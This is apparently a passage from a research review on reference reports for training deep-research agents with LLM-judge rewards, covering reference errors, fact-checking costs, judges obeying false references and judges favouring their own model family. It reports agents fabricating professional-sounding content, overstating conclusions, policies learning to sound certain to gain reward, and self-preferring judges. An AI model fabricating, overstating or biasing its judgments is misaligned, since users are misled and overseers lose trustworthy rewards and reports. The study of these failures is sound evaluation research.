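Gemini's reports were about the same length on all four question sets, with medians between 4,687 and 5,122 words, while Sol's medians ranged from 1,514 to 3,979. Some products write short reports. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives an average of 1,245 tokens for Perplexity, probably fewer than 1,000 words, which is much shorter than the reports from the three other systems it covers.

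The last column comes closest to measuring hedging. The systems that use more documents also overstate more, but this seems to come from differences between products, not from length or sources. Among reports from the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference, and longer reports overstated only slightly more. Auditors have mostly measured length, sources and tone, and have looked much less at headings and tables.

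A developer who takes references from Gemini instead of GPT-5.6 or Claude gets reports with more sources and a more confident tone, and on many questions they are two to three times as long.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether a flaw in the references reaches the policy depends more on whether it takes the same form across references than on how common it is. *Random* errors differ from one reference to the next. For example, one report has the wrong date for the Amazon case, and another has an invented link about battery prices. *Systematic* errors are similar across many references, as when many reports omit the conditions of an experiment.

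If a question's checklist contains a false date, rollouts that repeat it get a higher reward. Learning that date doesn't help the policy on the next question, whose checklist has a different false item or none. Over thousands of questions, these errors have small, differing effects that largely cancel out, though they still add noise.

Suppose every checklist has 20 items, three of which are overstated conclusions, and the judge accepts only the confident version. A rollout that properly states the conditions on those conclusions loses up to 0.15 on every question, more than it would gain from two additional true findings. The policy can avoid this loss on every question just by learning to sound certain.

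Invented links and wrong dates look mostly random. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes repeated literature searches with three deep research products. The source lists overlapped little from one run to the next, so chance plays a large part in which sources a report uses. Length, tone and overstatement look systematic. Gemini's overstatement rate was at least 85% on all four question sets, and every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set.

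Developers are commonly advised to use several references. They can run one product several times, or run several products, and keep only the findings that recur. This removes most random errors but not errors that all the products share, and it may make the shared errors look more trustworthy because the references agree.

Some errors have a systematic cause even though their content is random. Singha Roy and colleagues checked the logs of two systems and found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, the models relied on search excerpts, which rarely include a study's limitations. Relying on excerpts therefore leads the models to omit different limitations in different reports.

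The way a system divides its work matters too. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) compared each component's output with its input in three open-source research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarizes several pages at once made mistakes in 62% of the sampled sentences. In MS-Agent, the component that summarizes one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9%. The systems also use different models, so the division of work may not explain the whole gap. The paper's automatic check agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

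The OPPO team developed 14 categories of recurring failure from about 1,000 reports, with five language models proposing categories and three experts helping to refine them. More than 39% of the failures occurred in the writing stage, where the team singles out what it calls strategic content fabrication, in which an agent fills a gap with unsupported material that sounds professional. More than 32% occurred in finding and checking evidence. These shares combine reports from open-source agents and commercial products, so the shares for any one source of references may differ.

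None of these audits traces an error from a reference into a trained model. The closest evidence comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who included two agents trained with reinforcement learning and found material overstatement in 59% to 68% of DR Tulu's conclusions and 55% to 73% of QUEST's. Those rates are similar to Claude Sonnet 5's or somewhat higher. But nobody scored the same models before training, so the overstatement could have come from the reward, the underlying model or the way the agents search.

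### Checking references before use

Because references are fixed texts, a developer can check and correct them once, then use them in every training run. How well this works depends on the type of error.

Invented links are easy to catch. Rao and colleagues published an 83-line tool that tests each address and looks up the failures in the archive. When three models used it while answering 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano did worse and sometimes proposed the same rejected links again. The models were writing answers with web search, not full research reports, but the method does not depend on length. However, a link check does not solve the larger problem of unsupported statements, most of which have a working link.

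Checking the claims is expensive. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads the report for context, searches for relevant papers, asks detailed questions of each one and then decides whether a claim has support. Using GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the test claims correctly, at $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. Older fact-checking programs, which look only at search excerpts, were right at most 58.5% of the time.

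A Gemini report has about 80 claims, by MiroMind's count. Checking all of them would cost about $93 with the full version and $17 with the cheap one, or about $280,000 and $50,000 for 3,000 questions. By comparison, the four references per question in *Writing-RL* cost 20 cents, and expert review of a task in DeepResearch Bench II costs roughly $150. Checking only the items that end up on a checklist would cost $28 or $5 per question, assuming 24 items, the average for GPT-5's checklists in the study by Mei and colleagues.

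The reported figures imply that the full version catches a little under 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects about 12% of supported ones. A checklist with 18 true items and 2 false ones would keep about 16 true items and, on average, less than half a false one, so the false share would drop from 10% to about 3%. The cheap version catches about 60% of unsupported claims and would leave a false share of about 5%. Losing true items may do harm if the checker tends to reject findings that are hard to confirm, because the checklist will then favour well-known facts over the obscure ones that make deep research worthwhile.

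Checking reports is slow and error-prone even for human experts. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check reports on questions from their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among the rest. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. They did much better when they reviewed an agent's verdict and evidence, reaching 90.9% after three rounds with increasingly strong agents. The work took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, checking one Gemini report would take more than 30 hours.

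Overstated conclusions need a different remedy, because a checker that looks for false facts may miss them. Singha Roy and colleagues had two systems rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents and an instruction to match each claim's confidence to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped much less. They didn't try this with Gemini, which has the most room to improve. A developer who buys finished reports from a closed product would have to add the rewriting step separately.

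Fact-checking also can't restore what a reference left out, but rewriting can help, at least when the writer gets new material. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the passages that their two search agents had collected and asked it to revise its reports. Its score on expert-written criteria rose from 64.4 to 76.4, while revising without new material added only 1.1 points. The reports revised with new material were nearly three times as long, so a developer who repairs references this way also changes their style.

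## Experiments that give a judge a good reference, a false one or none

A false date in a reference changes the reward only if the judge acts on it. Several teams have tested how judges use a reference by supplying, falsifying or removing it while keeping the question and answer the same. Others have trained models on reference answers they knew were wrong. Most of these experiments use short answers because the experimenters then know which answer is true.

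### What the reference adds in RACE

Du and colleagues tested how a reference affects a judge's evaluation of full research reports. They collected reports from four agents on each of the 50 Chinese tasks in DeepResearch Bench and had three experts score every report. Each task's four reports form six pairs, for 300 pairs in total. The team counted how often the judge preferred the same report in a pair as the experts did on average. They also compared the judge's ranking of each task's four reports with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

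| Version of the judge | Agreement on pairs | Match of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scoring prompt | 58.9% | 0.44 |
| Criteria for each task, no reference | 66.6% | 0.51 |
| Criteria and reference (full RACE) | 71.3% | 0.59 |
| Full RACE with the two reports swapped in position | 69.6% | 0.55 |
| Experts with one another | 68.4% | – |

The reference raises agreement by 4.8 points, or about 14 pairs. Adding the criteria to the simple prompt raises it more, by 7.7 points. Luck may explain part of the reference's gain. If removing the reference changed the judge's verdict on 50 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about seven, so a gain of 14 is suggestive but not conclusive.

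RACE agrees with the experts more often than they agree with one another, but this doesn't make it better than an expert. It was compared with the average of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one person's. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' scores were so inconsistent that the team left those tasks out of the ranking comparison.

Swapping the positions of the report and the reference lowers the result by 1.8 points, more than a third of what the reference adds. A constant bonus for whichever text came first would not change the judge's ranking of the four reports. The drop therefore means either that the position effect varies between reports, which GRPO can't cancel, or that the judge's marks are noisy. The net change was about five pairs, too few to tell which.

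The reference probably helps because a judge without one is too lenient. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured this leniency on difficult multiple-choice questions. Eleven models judged other models' answers without a reference, and each overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points.

### A correct reference can mislead

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether a reference helps a judge find factual errors. The test used news summaries containing 632 sentences, which people had already labelled as right or wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw each summary alone, with the original article, with a correct summary written by a person, or with both. The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags and the share of right sentences that it does not flag,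 so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge saw beside the summary | Balanced accuracy | Right sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference summary did not help the judge on its own, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest this happens because good summaries of the same article can include different facts. If a summary includes a true fact that the reference leaves out, the judge flags it as unsupported, even when the article confirms it. They tested only one set of summaries and one judge, but two further runs gave nearly the same scores.

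The reference helped on short factual questions. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 with a background text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

Research reports are more like summaries than short answers. If the model being trained finds a good traffic study from a city that the reference omits, a judge that compares the two texts may count the finding as an unsupported claim and penalize it. The checklists discussed earlier would not reward the finding, but they would not penalize it either.

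RACE's judge sees neither the sources nor the citations, so it is in much the same position as the judge that saw only the reference summary. The results from Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest that the reference does little to help RACE's judge catch false claims. The reference more likely improves agreement with experts by giving the judge the same report to compare against each time. If so, a reference with some errors might work almost as well as an accurate one, though Du and colleagues didn't test this.

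### References replaced by false answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that is wrong. They used 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and four sets of questions: about 1,000 each from three sets and 450 from a set that includes facts that change over time. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer, for example that Iceland is made up of volcanoes.
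2. Replace the reference answer with a false one. A *random* swap uses the answer to another question, as long as it is the same type of thing, so the number of University of California campuses becomes 126 instead of 10. A *plausible* swap uses a false answer that GPT-5 wrote to fit the question, so Iceland is made up of glaciers.
3. Write two candidate answers as full sentences, one that gives the true answer and one that repeats the false reference.
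4. Ask the judge whether each candidate is correct according to the reference.

A judge that follows its instructions accepts the candidate that repeats the false reference and rejects the true answer. On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true reference to 49.8% with the false one. With plausible swaps, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Qwen-2.5-72B had the lowest accuracy of any judge, 35.1%, on the same science questions with random swaps. GPT-5 stayed above 95% on all four sets with both kinds of swap.

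These accuracy figures combine two mistakes that have different effects on training, so the acceptance rates are more informative. For the science questions they are:

| Judge | Random swap: accepts the true answer | Random swap: accepts the false answer | Plausible swap: accepts the true answer | Plausible swap: accepts the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
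| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 59.2% | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% | 36.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |

GRPO pushes the policy towards whichever answer the judge accepts more often. With a random swap, GPT-4o rejects nearly everything, so the policy learns almost nothing from the question. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B accept the true answer more often, so training would still push the policy towards it. Training with GPT-5 as the judge would teach the policy to give the false answer.

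When the swapped-in answer is plausible, all four judges prefer the false answer, by 38 to 96 points. So some judges filter out absurd errors, but none filters out plausible ones. Most of the errors that audits find in model-written reports are plausible, such as a wrong month for the end of an investigation.

Lee and colleagues traced the failures to conflicts between the reference and what the judge had learned in training. When they used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the judge followed it about as well as a true one. Judges rejected the false reference more often when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They followed false references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is probably weak.

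Much of a research report covers recent or specialized topics, so a judge will often have little knowledge that conflicts with the reference and will probably follow it, including its errors. The worst case is an error that the reference and the judge share, because nothing in the process contradicts it.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. With random swaps on the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 48.7 points lower with the false reference than with the true one. Telling it to rely only on the reference cut the gap to 34.1 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning widened it to 66.2. In one example, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the candidate that matched the reference as incorrect. Larger models weren't consistently better, but reasoning models often were. On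 the same questions, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the non-reasoning version.

Neither behaviour is safe for training. A judge that follows its reference passes the reference's errors on to the policy. A judge that overrides its reference makes the reward depend on the judge's own knowledge, so it will also override a correct reference when that knowledge is out of date. For example, if a city abolished its parking minimums last month, a judge trained a year ago may treat a reference's correct report of the change as a mistake.

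### Judges that use their own answer

A judge without a reference may still compare the answer with one of its own. Kumar and colleagues found that, on short factual questions, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, but 20% when it saw the answer alone. They suspect that the question prompts the judge to recall its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

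Lin and colleagues made this comparison explicit by having the judge answer the question first, then use its own answer as the reference when judging the other model's. On the difficult multiple-choice questions, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets. They also warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalize a correct one. The threshold is consistent with that warning, although they didn't count how often this happens.

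When a judge writes its own references, the quality of its judging also depends more on its knowledge of the subject. Across 33 combinations of model and dataset, self-written references raised the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging other answers to it correctly by about 0.35 on average. A developer who has the judge write the references therefore needs a judge that could do the research well itself. The 30-billion-parameter model that Mei and colleagues trained on its own checklists may have collapsed because it lacked this ability.

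### Training on wrong reference answers

The most direct evidence about false references comes from models trained on them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that such training works almost as well as training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the 2025 study's dataset were right, and removed them.

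Trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, the model scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. When half were wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, including DAPO, failed to make up the drop.

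The wrong answers in this experiment came from the same Qwen model before training, so they were mistakes that the policy already tended to make. The policy's average reward was 149% higher with these references than with correct ones, because it could easily produce answers that matched the wrong ones. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought the run with wrong references was going better.

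Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They checked 600 training examples in a public dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7–12.1% lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

The effect of a wrong reference answer depends heavily on whether the policy can produce that answer, as the GRPO formula implies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested this on 800 mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. They replaced some reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, and others with the model's own wrong answers. If the model never writes the string, every rollout scores zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

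These wasted groups greatly reduced the gains from training. The model scored 24.8% on average before training. After training it scored 44.5% when 10% of the reference answers were unreachable strings, 38.7% at 30% and 36.1% at 50%.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues recovered this loss by correcting the references during training. When the policy's most common answer to a question stayed the same and became more frequent over several updates, the program made that answer the new reference. With unreachable strings as 50% of the references, this raised the score from 36.1% to 44.9%. *DE-Venus* (2026) repeats the test with both kinds of wrong answer at five error rates. When 90% of the references were wrong answers that the policy could produce, training deteriorated sharply and the correction recovered little. The method relies on the policy learning enough from the correct references that its most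 common answer is right even when the reference is wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found little harm when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models tolerated as much as 70% on mathematics and science, which they had seen often before reinforcement learning. Llama models got worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, an unfamiliar type of task. Zhu and Kang found less tolerance, but the two studies use different models and data, so neither gives a general limit.

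The Llama models' reward curves looked nearly the same at every level of wrong answers, even as their test results fell. Reward was also inflated in Zhu and Kang's experiment, so a developer can't use the reward curve to tell whether the references are good.

Speech recognition is a closer parallel to long reports because its output is long and can be partly right. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) uses transcripts written by one speech model to train another. In one test, a model trained to copy the transcripts got 13.83% of words wrong, while a model that used them only as references for a GRPO reward got 11.35% wrong. This is probably because copying teaches the model every mistake in the transcript, while a mistake that no rollout makes has little effect on GRPO training. Human transcripts still gave better results than machine-written ones, with 9.49% of words wrong in the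 best run.

### From short answers to long reports

These results apply most directly to checklists. A yes-or-no item such as "the report gives 2021 as the year of the rule change" works much like a short reference answer, so a judge like GPT-5 would probably grade reports by it even if the year is wrong.

The amount of damage is harder to infer from the mathematics results, because errors in a checklist are spread differently. If 10% of the answers to a set of short questions are wrong, the reward is completely wrong on one question in ten, whereas a checklist with 2 false items out of 20 still rewards 18 true findings on every question. The false items should therefore do less harm than the mathematics results suggest, at least until the policy covers nearly all the true items.

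The training experiments also mostly use random errors, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that AI-written supervision can contain systematic biases. For example, correcting references by majority vote wouldn't remove an overconfident tone if most rollouts already had it.

The results apply less well to RACE. Lee and colleagues told their judges that the reference was the standard of correctness, but RACE's prompt doesn't present either article as correct. When the two articles give different dates, the judge may mark down the one that conflicts with its knowledge, or it may not notice the difference among thousands of words. A false claim in the reference could even help the policy if the judge recognizes it and marks the reference down.

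None of these experiments planted errors in a full reference report, but a developer could. For example, they could take 100 questions with eight rollouts each, insert a few plausible false claims into each reference, and score all the rollouts against both versions. At the $0.13 per judgment that Du and colleagues report, the 1,600 judgments would cost about $208. If rollouts that happen to repeat a planted claim gain marks under the altered references, compared with the other rollouts, the judge is passing the reference's errors into the reward.

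## Experiments on judges that share a family with the reference

A reference can be free of errors and still distort the reward if the judge prefers it because of which model wrote it. In the original version of RACE, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each report beside a reference from Gemini Deep Research, a product built on the same model, so any self-preference or family preference in the judge could affect every score. Many teams have measured these preferences, mostly on short answers and almost always without showing the judge a reference. Only a few results come from research reports.

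### Telling favouritism from quality

A judge that ranks its own family's answers first may be right to do so. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of models judge each other's answers to everyday instructions. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three outside models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so despite the gap between the two judges, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers.

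*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious measure of family preference can be badly misleading. A judge from each of four open-weight families compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output, so the experiment measures only family preference. A family's *support* is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counted as half a win. A pair counts as a tie if the judge picks a different winner when the order changes.

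| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference | Own judge's support for this family minus its support for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

The last column is the obvious measure, and by that measure Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair. The fourth column holds the answers fixed and changes the judge, and there Qwen and Yi are equally biased. The reason is visible in a simple model of the scores:

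support = 0.5 + strength of the family's answers + extra support from this judge

Comparing one judge's support for different families gives 4/3 × (strength + extra support), so a strong family makes its judge look biased and a weak family hides its judge's bias. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. Comparing different judges on the same family gives 4/3 × extra support, because the strength cancels. The 4/3 comes from comparing one family or judge with the average of the other three.

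Comparing judges in this way assumes that the other judges are right on average. Awuni and colleagues checked this assumption with two human annotators, who agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. Adding the annotators' verdicts to the analysis barely changed the estimate of same-family support.

A judge's strictness can also hide its preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical evaluation from November 2026, the GPT judge Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Ranks don't depend on how harshly a judge marks, and by rank, every judge placed its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' requests, corrects for strictness by taking the gap between a judge's marks for itself and its marks for everyone else, then subtracting the same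 gap in the other judges' marks.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put these corrections into one regression with human ratings as the measure of quality:

judge's score = judge's strictness + slope × human score + self bonus + family bonus

The formula also has terms for the aspect under evaluation, such as completeness, and for random error. The slope accounts for a judge spreading its marks more narrowly than people do. For example, if people rate two answers at 0.5, a judge with a slope of 0.8 and a self bonus of 0.25 gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's.

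### How large the preference is

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models, and three trained annotators rated each answer on six aspects. The same nine models then judged the answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. The older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

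The bonuses were small, about 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but that is about as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The results held when the team controlled for length, removed the weakest models or replaced the human ratings with those of judges from other families. The method assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges rate answers as people do. If a judge rates long answers higher than people do and also writes long answers, the regression counts that as self-preference. This hardly matters for training, because the reward goes up either way.

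Most judges showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries, which raises concern about research reports. Spiliopoulou and colleagues caution that their summary data are older and may have appeared in the judges' training data.

In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the four model families gained between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points of support from judges in the same family, 6.7 on average. This may understate the preference, because the judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and every reversal counted as a tie. Among pairs with a consistent verdict, the gain was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that figure as a corrected estimate, because those pairs come disproportionately from the judges that reversed less often.

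Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) found similar leniency in newer models with *CAREBench*, which tests how models respond to requests that could endanger children. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. From 7,489 verdicts, they estimated how much a judge's decision depends on whether the response came from its own family, controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's average performance. The odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower for same-family responses (coefficient −0.350), so a response that would otherwise fail half the time would fail about 41% of the time. The three judges were also three of the five models tested, so "same family" here means the judge's own output.

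The bias left the order of the models essentially unchanged because the differences in quality were much larger. For example, GPT-5.4's coefficient was 1.834 relative to Claude Opus 4.6. Rollouts from a single policy differ much less than models from different companies do, so the same bias may matter more in training.

Checklists don't remove the preference altogether. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it with a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge over-credits models from its own family more than other models. For seven open-weight judges, the ratio was between 1.03 and 1.11 on tests of following instructions. On medical conversations, which are closer to research questions, it was between 0.72 and 1.22, so some judges over-credited their own family less than other models. GPT-5 had a ratio of 11.91 on programming tasks, but a ratio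 that high can come from two small error rates, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 often credits bad code.

Models from 2026 still show a preference for their own family. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. Sol was also the only judge to rank itself first. It did so by giving Claude Opus 5 an average score of 6.40, while the other judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29. K-Bench hides the models' names from the judges, but not their writing styles.

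### Why judges favour their relatives

To test the effect of writing style, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and then repeated the judging. They measured self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the outside panel's win rate for the same answers. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The drop was proportionally smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, from 8.4 to 5.9 points, and for Qwen2.5-72B, from 2.0 to 1.2. A shared style therefore removed roughly 30% to 60% of the self-preference.

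Awuni and colleagues found that overall similarity between a judge's writing and an answer did not predict the judge's support for that answer. Their measure compares the general meaning and style of two texts, but it doesn't capture features such as lists, headings or hedging. Research reports have many of these features, and RACE removes only the citations.

Self-preference also depends on training data. Chen and colleagues trained two untuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 200,000 conversations, and their self-preference fell to 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' tuned versions, which learned from different data, had 6.1 and 7.6 points. (The paper also gives starting values of 10.5 and 2.1 points, but it labels them with the names of the tuned versions, so it is unclear which models they describe.) Shared data may therefore be part of what makes models a "family", and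 a Qwen model that learns to write from Gemini's reports could to some extent join Gemini's.

The third possible explanation is predictability. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to the words in the first 400 characters of each answer. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per word to text from their own family as to text from other families. When the analysis accounted for this, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

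Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as a causal share. Text from the judge's own family might be both easier to predict and better in some way the judge correctly values. Separating the two would take an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed, which they haven't run. If predictability is a cause, though, it affects training more than family membership does, because a policy of any origin can learn to write text that the judge can easily predict.

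Larger judges seem less biased, at least among open-weight models. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, self-preference was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Models that could reason step by step before answering weren't reliably less biased. A developer can't rely on size alone to remove the bias, since the largest commercial models in K-Bench and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* still favoured themselves.

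### What happens when the judge sees a reference

None of these experiments gave the judge a reference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test with and without references, using models that can read images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once given only the image and the caption, and once also given ten captions that people had written for the image.

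They averaged the scores for every combination of judge and writer, and standardized the averages first within each judge and then within each writer. The resulting number shows how far a judge's opinion of a writer lies above the other judges' opinion of the same writer, in standard deviations. All twelve models favoured themselves in both rounds. The references changed the amount:

| Judge | Self-preference without references | Self-preference with references |
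|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |

A reference doesn't reliably make a judge fairer. Adding one raised the self-preference of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that RACE used, and halved GPT-4o's. Koyama and colleagues don't explain why the models respond differently. Part of the change may come from the measure, because each judge's score depends on the other eleven judges. Leaving out a single judge raised Qwen2.5-VL's score with references from 0.49 to 0.93.

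The task is also very different from writing research reports. The captions average about a dozen words, and the judge can check them against the picture, whereas RACE's judge never sees the sources of a 5,000-word report. More importantly, people wrote the references, so the experiment shows how a neutral reference affects a judge's opinion of its own captions. It doesn't measure whether a judge is more lenient toward a reference from its own family.

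### Evidence from research reports

RACE's own validation comes closer. Du and colleagues tried four judges on the 300 pairs of reports that experts had rated, all with the same Gemini references:

| Judge | Agreement with experts on pairs | Match of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 0.59 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 70.9% | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.8% | 0.64 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 68.1% | 0.52 |

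Gemini agreed with the experts on one or two more pairs out of 300 than o4-mini and Claude did, which is no real difference, and Claude matched the experts' rankings somewhat better. This suggests that sharing a family with the reference did not badly damage Gemini's judgment, because the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic should otherwise have agreed with the experts more often.

The comparison can't show whether Gemini overrates the reference. If Gemini scores the reference too high, every report's score falls but the order of the reports stays the same, and agreement with the experts depends only on that order. Du and colleagues also didn't try references from another product. A full test would use two judges and references from two companies in every combination, as Awuni and colleagues did with judges and answers.

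The comparison also does not rule out moderate favouritism towards Gemini's reports among those under evaluation. If Gemini Deep Research was one of the four agents, as seems likely, its reports appear in 150 of the 300 pairs. A preference of 6.7 points, the average in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, would change about ten of those verdicts, and some of the changes would correct mistakes. Gemini's lead over o3 is also about ten pairs, so ordinary differences in how well the models judge could hide a bias of that size.

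Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, graded reports on 65 questions about AI research against criteria from experts, with no reference report. Two judges checked 931 criteria for each of three products. These are the shares of criteria that the reports met, weighted by importance:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.692 | 0.810 |
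| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant under the Claude judge (p = 0.003) but not under the Gemini judge (p = 0.219). Favouritism would have produced the opposite pattern. Including Grok changes the result, because the Gemini judge scored both leading products higher than the Claude judge did but raised Grok's score much less. By K-Bench's subtraction method, Gemini's reports lead the average of the other two by 0.116 under the Gemini judge and 0.093 under the Claude judge, a small same-family bonus of 0.023. The sign of the effect depends on which products are compared, and with only two judges, neither result is firm.

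*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) had judges from three model families, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, evaluate the same 80 reports on 20 questions. The reports came from OpenAI, Gemini, Claude and LongCat, a system from the Chinese company Meituan. DeepSeek ranked the four systems in the same order as GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with GPT-5.5's because it put LongCat above OpenAI and Claude.

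The rankings differ only in those two swaps, so the Gemini judge didn't move Gemini's own reports past any other system. On the full set of 40 questions, GPT-5.5 scored Gemini's reports lowest of these four. The GPT judge's ranking also doesn't look like favouritism towards OpenAI, since a judge from an unrelated company agreed with it. Wu and colleagues work for or with Meituan, and they chose GPT-5.5 as their main judge even though Gemini ranked Meituan's system higher.

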